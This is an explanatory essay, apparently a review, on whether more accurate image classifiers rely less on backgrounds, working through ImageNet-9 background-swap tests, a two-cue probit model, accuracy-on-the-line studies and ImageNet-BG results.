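# Do more accurate and larger image classifiers rely less on backgrounds?

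## What it means for a classifier to rely on the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for the main object in it, such as "beetle" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs. An object's surroundings are often correlated with its label. For example, cows are often photographed on grass and buses on roads. A classifier can therefore find the right label partly by using the background. Background reliance is how much its prediction depends on the pixels outside the labelled object.

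Image classifiers still rely on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 current models and found that every one lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object. It is harder to say whether better models rely on backgrounds less. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of this question, concluded that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less, but it also found that more accurate models are better at guessing the label from the background alone.

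### An insect on a leaf

If we take a photograph of an insect on a leaf, cut out the insect along its outline and paste it onto a different scene, we get a composite image. The insect's pixels have not changed, so a classifier that used only those pixels would return the same label as before.

Xiao and colleagues made several such versions of one insect photograph and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used network. The network labeled the original "insect", along with two versions that had a new background and one that had no insect. It mislabeled the version with the insect alone on black and the version whose new background came from a different class of object.

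This is unsurprising given how networks learn. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible label. A formula called the loss converts the probability of the correct label, *p*, into a penalty, usually −log *p*. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. The loss does not distinguish the insect's pixels from the leaf's. If leaves appear behind insects more often than behind dogs, a network that raises the probability of "insect" whenever it detects a leaf will usually have a lower average penalty. Training therefore favours the use of any cue, meaning any property of an image that a model can use to predict the label.

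Ordinary testing does not reveal whether a classifier relies on the background. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and all three rules score equally well on new images with the same layout. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. They call a rule a shortcut if it succeeds on test images that resemble the training images but fails on images that differ systematically. In their standard example from real photographs, a classifier that depends on grass to recognize cows will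 miss a cow on a beach.

### ImageNet and the models trained on it

Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them as similar as breeds of dog. A model's ImageNet accuracy is the share of validation photographs, which are not used in its training, that it labels correctly. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) drew 40 models from a public library, and their accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) points out that ImageNet's photographs tend to show objects against typical backgrounds and from stereotyped angles, so a model can gain accuracy by getting better at using backgrounds to identify objects.

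The models include convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small learned filters across the image and combines local patterns into larger ones over many layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes information between any two of them, however far apart. In many vision transformers, an extra element called the class token collects information from all the patches, both object and background, and the model uses that token to choose the label.

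Models also differ in their pretraining, the training on a large general dataset that comes before a model is tested on, or adapted to, a particular task. Supervised pretraining uses human labels, while self-supervised pretraining uses a task that needs none, such as filling in a hidden part of a photograph. A CLIP model is trained on images and their captions, which moves the numerical representation of an image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with short texts containing the class names and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which a researcher continues training the model on examples of the new task, sometimes adjusting only the final layer.

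### What "better" can mean

"Better" can refer to at least four properties of a classifier, and studies of background reliance do not all vary the same one.

A model's ImageNet accuracy doesn't show how it reaches its answers. Networks of very different sizes can also have similar accuracy. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 reach 77.2% and 77.6% on ImageNet, although EfficientNet-b0 has only about a fifth as many parameters. Adding training data is a separate change from adding parameters, and it may not reduce reliance on backgrounds, because a larger collection of photographs can contain the same regularities as a smaller one. If cows stand on grass in a million pictures, ten million pictures from the same sources will mostly repeat the association. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that scaling up a dataset does not by itself remove shortcuts.

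Researchers can improve training data by changing what the images contain, regardless of how many there are. For example, they can paste each object onto random backgrounds before training, so that the background no longer helps a network predict the label.

The most accurate published networks tend to be large, and many also had more pretraining data and newer training methods. A trend across such models can show that reliance on the background falls as accuracy rises, but it cannot show which of these factors is responsible.

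### How ImageNet-9 separates object and background

To measure reliance, a researcher has to vary the background while keeping the object. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 for this purpose, and many later studies reuse it. It groups 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The classes had to be broad because too few ImageNet photographs have a bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the object is. They also make the test lenient, because a network pretrained on all 1,000 classes is marked correct for any label within the right broad class, even if it mistakes one breed of dog for another.

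The researchers kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box. A program called GrabCut then traced the object's outline inside the box, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. Five versions of the test images matter most here.

| Version | What happens to the object | Background | The insect example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Its own | The insect on its leaf |
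| Only-BG-T | Strips of background cover its box | Its own | The leaf without the insect |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | Random, from the same class | The insect on a background from an insect photograph |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | Random, from a random class | The insect on, say, a background from a fish photograph |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | Random, from the next class in a fixed order | The insect always on a background from one particular other class |

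Only-BG-T also supplies the backgrounds for the three Mixed versions. To make it, the researchers covered the object with repeated copies of the largest rectangular strip outside its bounding box. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions because such a network might have learned to fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect, which would put back what they wanted to remove.

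The background carries no information about the label in Mixed-Rand, while in Mixed-Next it is consistently from a wrong class. Mixed-Next is therefore the harder test for a model that depends on the background.

### Swap drop, background gap and background-only accuracy

Three quantities recur in the studies, and they answer different questions:

- swap drop = accuracy on original images − accuracy on the same objects with new backgrounds
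- background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand
- background-only accuracy = accuracy at naming the original object's class after the object has been removed

The swap drop and the background gap can differ widely for the same model. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its swap drop with random backgrounds, from Original to Mixed-Rand, is 19.9 percentage points, but its background gap, from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, is only 6.0. The other 13.9 points are lost between Original and Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the right class.

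Much of that loss may have little to do with what the background depicts. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges around the object and sometimes traces of the old scene, and these artefacts can cause errors whatever the new background is. Mixed-Same is a fairer baseline than Original because it contains the same kinds of artefact as Mixed-Rand, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely cancels their effect. With Original as the baseline, a newer model that was only less affected by rough edges would appear to rely less on backgrounds.

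Li's experiments confirm that traces of editing can affect a classifier's accuracy. Li pasted each of 800 objects back onto its own surroundings, which changes almost nothing except these traces, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, two failed this check on one set of photographs and six on another.

The background gap may instead understate how much a model relies on the background. It measures only the effect of changing the background's class, and a model may use much finer detail. A random background from the same broad class fits the object less well than the original one. For example, a duck may end up among the branches behind a jay, at the wrong scale. Some of the 13.9 points could therefore reflect real use of the original scene, which the gap leaves out.

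Background-only accuracy measures how well a model can classify an image from the background alone. Because the test never puts object and background in conflict, a model might score well on it and still classify by the object whenever one is visible.

### Context in human vision

People also use the background to recognise objects, so a classifier that does so is not necessarily defective. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, give the example of a truck at night, which people recognise easily on the road but not when it is cropped out and shown alone. They describe earlier experiments in which people named degraded objects correctly more than 70% of the time within a scene and 37% of the time without it. In their own experiments, 72 people recognised degraded objects in scenes about as often as intact objects shown alone (76.7%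 against 75.8%), so the scene made up for the missing detail.

Context helps recognition more when the object itself provides little information. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second, either whole or cropped tightly around one object. For the smallest objects, about one degree of the visual field wide, people were 4.7 times as accurate with the whole photograph as with the crop. For objects eight times as wide, they were only 1.1 times as accurate. When the researchers pasted an object into a photograph from a different class, people were less accurate than with the tight crop. Composites cause problems for people as well as machines, since even a matching scene helped less after pasting than the original scene had. Zhang and colleagues suggest unnatural edges, wrong relative sizes and the loss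 of details specific to each image as possible reasons.

Psychologists have not always agreed that a fitting scene helps people recognise an object. Early demonstrations of the effect used line drawings and a forced choice between answers. Later researchers criticised this method and struggled to replicate the effect, according to *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025). Experiments with photographs have since supported it. For example, *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer, Schmidt and Võ, 2021) found that people name an object that suits the scene, such as perfume in a bathroom, more accurately than one that does not, such as a pinecone there.

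People and classifiers both seem to use context, but Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's answers much less. Xiao and colleagues add that a person can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs without the background, so a classifier that needs the background in those photographs is relying on it more than a person would have to. It is reasonable to use the road to guess that a blurred shape is a car, but a classifier that mislabels a sharp, fully visible insect because the background has changed is making an error. Such errors matter most when the model has to work in places where objects no longer appear in their usual scenes.

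### The question in testable form

The question of whether better classifiers rely less on backgrounds divides into four narrower ones. The first is whether the background gap shrinks as ImageNet accuracy increases, and whether background-only accuracy falls or rises. The second is whether more accurate models lose less accuracy on unedited photographs when an animal appears somewhere unusual. The third is whether noise added only to the background hurts these models less, relative to the same noise on the object. The fourth is whether any of these measurements changes when only the number of parameters, the training data or the pretraining is varied. A smaller gap could come from weaker use of the background, stronger use of the object, or stronger use of both with the object gaining more.

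## Why the accuracy gap alone cannot settle the question

A classifier can become more reliant on the background and still lose less accuracy when the background changes. A simple model with two cues shows how this happens and which other measurements would help explain a shrinking accuracy gap.

### A model with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two classes, insect and fish. It adds up its evidence for the correct class into one score and answers correctly if the score is above zero. The object contributes an amount *m*. The background contributes *b* if it agrees with the object (an insect on a leaf) and −*b* if it conflicts (an insect on a coral reef). Photographs also differ in clarity, pose and lighting, which the model represents as random noise with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives three accuracies:

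- background agrees: Φ(*m* + *b*)
- background conflicts: Φ(*m* − *b*)
- object removed: Φ(*b*)

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *x*. The third line is the model's version of background-only accuracy, which would be 50% with random guessing.

| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object evidence *m* | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Background evidence *b* | 0.3 | 0.5 |
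| Accuracy, background agrees | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy, background conflicts | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy gap | 17.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Background-only accuracy | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Ratio *b*/*m* | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The strong classifier relies on the background less if we measure reliance by the accuracy gap or the ratio *b*/*m*, but more if we measure it by *b* itself or by background-only accuracy.

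The gap shrinks because a swap can only change answers that were already close. Replacing an agreeing background with a conflicting one lowers the score by 2*b*, which turns a right answer into a wrong one only if the score was between 0 and 2*b*. As *m* grows, fewer photographs have scores in that range. For small *b*, the gap is roughly 2*b* times the height of the normal curve at *m*. That height is 0.290 at *m* = 0.8 and 0.054 at *m* = 2.0, so the same amount of background evidence produces a gap less than a fifth as large in the stronger classifier.

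### Converting accuracies to the probit scale

The probit scale undoes this compression. It replaces each accuracy with the value of *x* for which Φ(*x*) equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.25 on this scale, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 1.10.

In probits, the weak classifier's accuracies of 86.4% and 69.1% are 1.1 and 0.5. Their difference, 2*b*, is 0.6, and their average, *m*, is 0.8. The strong classifier's values are 2.5 and 1.5, a difference of 1.0. The difference in probits therefore shows the growth in background evidence that the gap in percentage points hides. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) has the same factor of two in its analysis of linear classifiers, where reversing a spurious feature (one whose link to the label holds in the training data but not in general)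 reduces the classifier's margin by twice that feature's contribution.

The factor depends on the kind of swap. On a plain grey background the score is *m* plus noise, so the difference from an agreeing background is *b*, not 2*b*. Random backgrounds sometimes agree with the object by chance, so the result is a mixture of cases where the background agrees and cases where it doesn't.

Probit differences are also sensitive to a few images when accuracy is near 100%. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test images, so eight fewer errors would raise a classifier from 99.4% to 99.6%. That adds 0.14 on the probit scale, as much as a gain of about five percentage points near 69%. For the best classifiers, a few wrong labels or bad cut-outs could therefore affect probit differences more than any real difference in how they use backgrounds.

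### Where the model may fail

Because the noise always has variance 1, *m* and *b* measure evidence relative to noise. If the weak classifier's noise halves and nothing else changes, *m* and *b* double to 1.6 and 0.6. The accuracy gap falls to 14.5 points and the probit difference doubles, but *b*/*m* stays at 0.375. A rise in *b* may therefore mean only that the classifier has become less noisy overall.

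The probit difference can also fall without any change in how a classifier treats backgrounds. Suppose each cue has its own noise, and the classifier weights each cue by how informative it is. If the object's signal is *s* and the background's is *t*, the two probit values are (*s*² ± *t*²)/√(*s*² + *t*²). With *t* fixed at 0.5, doubling *s* from 1 to 2 lowers the probit difference from 0.45 to 0.24. The weight on the background doesn't change, and background-only accuracy stays at 69.1%. But the classifier gives more weight to the object, which adds more of the object's noise and makes the background's contribution smaller relative to the total noise.

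Real tests have more than two classes, so a converted accuracy only approximates *m* + *b* or *m* − *b*. In practice, *b* also varies across combinations of object and background. When Li compared objects on real backgrounds with the same objects on grey, a group of 20 classifiers lost 51.3 points on average for airplanes in front of buildings, but no more than 2.1 points for dogs on any of eight backgrounds. *b* may also be larger when the object is small or blurred.

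### Rival explanations of a shrinking gap

At least five changes could shrink the gap. The table shows the effects of four of them, starting from the weak classifier's gap of 17.3 points.

| Change | Accuracy, background agrees | Accuracy gap | Probit difference | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 17.3 points | 0.6 | 61.8% |
| Weaker background use (*b* falls to 0.1) | 81.6% | 5.8 points | 0.2 | 54.0% |
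| Stronger object use (*m* rises to 2.0) | 98.9% | 3.4 points | 0.6 | 61.8% |
| Stronger use of both (*m* = 2.0, *b* = 0.5) | 99.4% | 6.1 points | 1.0 | 69.1% |
| A third cue that moves with the object (adds 1.2) | 98.9% | 3.4 points | 0.6 | 61.8% |

Weaker background use alone would lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background usually agrees with the object. So if *b* falls as classifiers become more accurate, *m* must rise by more. In that case, the probit difference and background-only accuracy should both fall as ImageNet accuracy rises. Xiao and colleagues found that background-only accuracy rises, which fits better with stronger use of both cues.

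If a third cue survives a background swap, the swap cannot show whether a classifier is using that cue or making better use of the object. Surface texture, for example, can survive the swap, and a classifier can use it without recognising the object's shape. Classifiers also use cues that few people would think to test. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that ImageNet models use a watermark as a cue for the class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the validation images lowered accuracy by 10.7% on average across models, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Only a test that changes the cue can detect this kind of reliance.

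The fifth explanation is better tolerance of pasting artefacts. If pasting removes 0.5 units of evidence from the weak classifier, whatever the new background, the swap drop from original photographs to conflicting composites is 36.4 points. It falls to 17.3 if the classifier learns to ignore the artefacts. Comparing the two kinds of composite with each other removes only part of this effect. The gap between them still falls from 22.6 to 17.3 percentage points, although *b* has not changed, because the artefacts had moved more photographs close to the decision boundary, where the background can change the answer. On the probit scale the gap is 0.6 in both cases, so it is safest to convert the accuracies to that scale before comparing composites with each other.

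### Accuracy on the line

A shrinking gap is less surprising given that a model's accuracy on a changed test set can often be predicted from its accuracy on the original one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new images from its training source and on images from a shifted source. They plotted one accuracy against the other on probit axes, and for many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

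*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a simple account of why classifiers' accuracies on two test sets might lie on a line. Each photograph has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill *s* and labels a photograph correctly with probability Φ(*s* − difficulty). Its accuracy on the whole set, on the probit scale, is then (*s* − μ)/√(1 + σ²). A second test set with a different μ and σ gives another linear function of *s*, so the two accuracies lie on a line. Because this account describes each classifier by a single skill, it cannot represent a difference in the cues used by two equally accurate classifiers.

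Miller and colleagues also proved a version for linear classifiers and two classes. They assume that the shift multiplies the useful signal by α and the noise by γ, and moves the data in a random direction. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is then close to α/γ times the original, and the error approaches zero as the number of input dimensions grows. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. A conflicting background breaks this condition because it reverses a signal that helped the classifier during training.

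The straightness of the line is not strong evidence for any of these models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) got an equally good fit for ImageNet with the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fit the data as well with two straight line segments on the ordinary scale as with the probit, and suggests that the probit's success may be a coincidence.

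The slope is more useful. In the two-cue model, the horizontal position of a classifier is *m* + *b* and its vertical position, for conflicting backgrounds, is *m* − *b*. Between a weaker and a stronger classifier, the slope is

(change in *m* − change in *b*) / (change in *m* + change in *b*)

A slope of 1 means that *b* has stayed the same, and a slope above 1 means that it has fallen. A slope between 0 and 1 means that *b* has risen by less than *m*, and a negative slope means that it has risen by more than *m*. The two classifiers in the worked example give a slope of 0.71. Classifiers can therefore fit a rising line well while using the background more and more, and the gap in percentage points can shrink all along that line.

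For this reason, Miller and colleagues recommend judging a method meant to improve robustness by whether it puts a model above the line that ordinary training produces. A model further along the same line has a smaller gap simply because it is more accurate.

### When the background still agrees with the label

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line, often cited as evidence that spurious cues do little harm in practice, results from faults in the test sets. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they call those datasets misspecified for measuring this reliance. For example, a classifier that recognises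 grass will still do well on photographs from another country if the cows in them are also on grass.

In the two-cue model, a classifier with *m* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8 scores 86.4% when the background agrees, the same as the weak classifier with *m* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3. On a harder test set where the backgrounds still agree and both kinds of evidence shrink by the same factor, the two classifiers again have equal accuracy. Their accuracies differ only when the background conflicts, where the first scores 30.9% and the second 69.1%. A trend on a test set like ImageNet-V2, which researchers built to resemble the original, is therefore weak evidence about how much classifiers rely on backgrounds.

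The reverse inference is weaker, because a line does not prove that the link between background and label is intact. In the two-cue model, a rising line can survive even a complete reversal of the backgrounds, provided that *b* grows in proportion to *m* and stays smaller. It is better to check how the test images were made. This is easy for ImageNet-9, since its makers chose the backgrounds, but harder for photographs from the wild. Miller and colleagues' wildlife test, for example, uses camera traps at new locations, where the angle and lighting differ as well as the background. In that test, a line accounted for 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained from scratch.

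Other experiments support the claim that spurious cues disrupt the linear relation between accuracy on the original and shifted data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that probit axes straighten the relation for datasets without spurious correlations but leave it curved for datasets with them. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) plotted several tests this way, including the Backgrounds Challenge, which is based on ImageNet-9, and found that the relation was not always linear. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits coloured so that colour usually indicated the label. More accurate models also did better on the shifted digits when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. The paper adds that larger datasets do not solve this problem and may make it worse.

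More accurate models can also have a smaller average gap yet make more errors on particular kinds of photograph. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. To guard against chance patterns, they chose the images with one set of models and checked them with another. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all the images but −0.77 over a selected group of about 1,000 (16%). This group tended to include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and to leave out bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The correlation stayed positive for images chosen at random and was almost zero for the images that models most often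 got wrong, so the selected group was not simply the hardest images. The search does not identify the cue responsible, which could be lighting as easily as the scene.

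## Swapping in random or plain backgrounds

If more accurate classifiers use the background less, their background gap should shrink on the probit scale as well as in percentage points. Xiao and colleagues published each network's accuracy on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand sets, so the gap can be computed on both scales. Their 2020 results cover only convolutional networks. Later tests with plain, textured and real backgrounds also include transformers and CLIP-style models.

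### The ImageNet-9 comparison

Xiao and colleagues tested ten networks, five trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and five trained on only the nine broad classes. The second group's training set, IN-9L, is about four times as large as ImageNet-9's because it includes photographs without a bounding box. The table lists each group from least to most accurate. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracies and does not appear in the paper.

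| Training data | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap (points) | Background gap (probits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 0.29 |
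| ImageNet | DPN-92 | 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 0.30 |
| IN-9L | AlexNet | – | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 0.61 |
| IN-9L | ShuffleNet | – | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 | 0.61 |
| IN-9L | ResNet-50 | – | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 0.58 |
| IN-9L | Wide-ResNet-50x2 | – | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 0.54 |
| IN-9L | VGG16-BN | – | 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 0.57 |

The least accurate network in each group has the largest gap in percentage points, but the gap does not always shrink as accuracy rises. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, although two others are more accurate.

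Xiao and colleagues also plotted ImageNet-trained networks' accuracy on each version of the test images against their ImageNet accuracy, and fitted a straight line for each version. Every line rises, including those for images without the object. The lines for the three Mixed versions rise faster than the line for Only-BG-T, and the Mixed lines move closer together as ImageNet accuracy increases. Xiao and colleagues conclude from these trends that better models exploit background correlations more but are also more robust to changes in the background. In their abstract, they describe this robustness as depending on backgrounds less.

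The table shows that the choice of baseline also matters. ResNet-50 has a gap of 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on IN-9L, a difference that the researchers could not fully explain. Its swap drop, from Original to Mixed-Rand, is almost the same (19.9 and 20.7 points). Unlike the ImageNet-trained version, the IN-9L version loses most of this accuracy only when the class of the background changes. For Wide-ResNet-50x2, the ImageNet-trained version has the smaller gap but the larger swap drop, so which version is more robust depends on the measure.

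### The same gaps in probits

From AlexNet to VGG16-BN, the gap falls by 41% when measured in percentage points but by only 6% when measured in probits, from 0.61 to 0.57. Most of the apparent improvement occurs because the same probit gap equals fewer percentage points at high accuracy. If AlexNet kept its probit gap but its accuracy on Mixed-Same rose to VGG16-BN's 91.0%, its gap would shrink from 22.0 to 14.2 points, which accounts for 7.8 of the 9.0 points by which the gap actually narrowed.

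The ImageNet-trained networks give the claim a little more support. Their probit gaps are 0.36, 0.37, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.30, so the three most accurate networks have smaller gaps than the other two. But the gap does not shrink steadily as accuracy rises, and by the same calculation, compression accounts for 3.7 of the 5.8 points between MobileNet-v3 and DPN-92.

Five networks are also too few to establish a trend. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the gap is −0.76 in percentage points and −0.50 in probits, but with five networks a correlation must be stronger than −0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Four of the five have ImageNet accuracies within three points of each other, so MobileNet-v3 strongly influences the correlation. Each probit gap has a standard error of roughly 0.03, if we treat the two sets of 4,050 composites as independent samples, so the change from 0.61 to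 0.57 could easily be chance.

The swap drop does not show a decline any more clearly. Among the IN-9L networks, it falls from 32.5 points for AlexNet to 19.6 for VGG16-BN, but in probits it rises from 1.01 to 1.21. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, it falls from 34.9 points for MobileNet-v3 to 19.2 for DPN-92, but in probits it falls only from 1.19 to 1.09. These figures include the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting, and they are sensitive to a few images because accuracies are near 97%.

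Better models depend less on backgrounds in the sense that they lose fewer correct answers when the background is random. These ten networks are weak evidence that the background contributes less to a better model's decision. The results fit better with the explanation that better models use more evidence from the object and roughly the same amount from the background.

Later results on ImageNet-9 do not follow a simple trend either. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found that ViT, the original vision transformer, coped better with changed backgrounds than BiT, a large pretrained convolutional network, but worse than the much smaller ResNet-50. The paper calls this surprising and suggests that ViT may lose important local structure by cutting the image into small patches.

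*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared three ways of training on images and captions, using the same transformer and data for each. The researchers froze each trained model and fitted a linear classifier to its features on ImageNet-9's original photographs. Their own method was the most accurate on all three test sets and had the smallest drop from Original to Mixed-Rand, 17.2 points against 18.7 for InfoNCE and 18.1 for SigLIP, two established methods. It also lost the least on Mixed-Same. Subtracting the Mixed-Same drop from the Mixed-Rand drop gives a background gap of 11.3 points for the new method, 12.1 for InfoNCE and 11.1 for SigLIP, so SigLIP has the smallest gap by a slight margin. The new method's advantage over SigLIP comes from losing less accuracy when the new background is of the right class, which could reflect better tolerance of pasting as much as weaker use of the scene.

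### White and textured backgrounds

A second 2020 study, *Time for a Background Check!* by Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, reached almost the same two-part conclusion with more networks. It tested 32 publicly available networks, from the small ResNet-18 to networks pretrained on about a billion images. It used 31,801 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, leaving out those where the object covered less than 5% or more than 70% of the image, because very small objects are hard to recognise alone and very large ones leave little background to replace.

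Sehwag and colleagues kept each object and replaced its background with plain white or a texture. All the networks lost a lot of accuracy, but the more accurate ones lost less. When the researchers covered the object instead, the more accurate networks were also better at guessing the label from the rest of the image. The researchers describe the networks as differing in "expressive power", roughly the range of patterns they can represent, but they ordered them by accuracy on unmodified photographs. The networks differ in architecture, training data and size, so the trend cannot be attributed to any one of these.

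The trend is more convincing here than in ImageNet-9 because the paper tests a wider range of networks than ImageNet-9's five ImageNet-trained ones. However, the paper shows ImageNet accuracies only as points on a graph, so there are no exact figures to convert to probits. It also has no equivalent of Mixed-Same to separate the effect of losing the scene from the effects of cutting out the object, and the researchers acknowledge errors in the bounding boxes that locate the objects.

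Accuracy fell much more with textured backgrounds than with white ones. On VOC12, a smaller collection of everyday photographs, it fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures. On Caltech101, another small collection, it fell from 94% to 85% with white backgrounds and to 74% with textures. A texture doesn't show a scene that belongs to another class, but its patterns may still lead a network to predict one.

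### Removing context and supplying the wrong context

A plain background removes evidence for the right class, while a background from another class also adds evidence for a wrong one. In the two-cue model, a background from another class therefore lowers accuracy twice as much as a plain one, measured on the probit scale.

The appendix of the ImageNet-9 paper has the numbers to test this. Xiao and colleagues ran their IN-9L-trained ResNet-50 on the same kinds of object with four backgrounds:

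| Background | Accuracy | Probits |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same class (Mixed-Same) | 89.9% | 1.28 |
| Black | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| Random, random class (Mixed-Rand) | 75.6% | 0.69 |
| Random, next class (Mixed-Next) | 71.2% | 0.56 |

The model predicts that accuracy on black backgrounds falls halfway between accuracy on same-class and next-class backgrounds, at 0.92 probits or 82.1%. The actual figure is 84.1%. For a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set, the model predicts 61.9% and the actual figure is 63.2%. Both predictions are close, so for these two networks a black background acts roughly like an absence of evidence.

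Random backgrounds are mostly misleading. With nine classes, about eight in nine random backgrounds come from a wrong class and point the network towards a particular wrong answer. So a drop in accuracy measured with random backgrounds is not comparable with one measured on white or grey.

A network can also do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Xiao and colleagues trained one network only on objects against black backgrounds. It reached 84.2% accuracy on new objects against black, but only 35.9% on objects against random backgrounds. Its training images contained no scenes, so it never had to learn to ignore them.

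### ImageNet-BG

Piekarek and Szyc (2025) ran both kinds of test on newer models. For *ImageNet-BG*, they built a set of 434,121 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with detailed object outlines. They pasted the objects onto "abstract" backgrounds (including white, black and random noise) and "real" ones from collections of scenes and textures. They tested 13 models, including convolutional networks from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-L, the transformers ViT-L and SwinV2-B, and MaxViT-T, which combines the two designs. The table gives the models' accuracies over all classes. The two probit columns are again calculated from the published figures.

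| Model | Unaltered | Abstract | Real | Drop, unaltered to real (points) | Drop, unaltered to real (probits) | Drop, abstract to real (probits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 25.4 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 74.5% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 16.8 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 51.5% | 24.3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| VGG 19 | 76.3% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 16.1 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
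| RegNetY 800MF | 78.5% | 65.0% | 59.2% | 19.3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Inception V3 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 63.7% | 15.3 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| ResNet 152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 18.0 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| EfficientNet B3 | 82.8% | 73.4% | 68.4% | 14.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6% | 75.1% | 70.8% | 12.9 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet V2-M | 84.3% | 76.2% | 72.3% | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
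| MaxViT-T | 84.5% | 76.4% | 72.8% | 11.7 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
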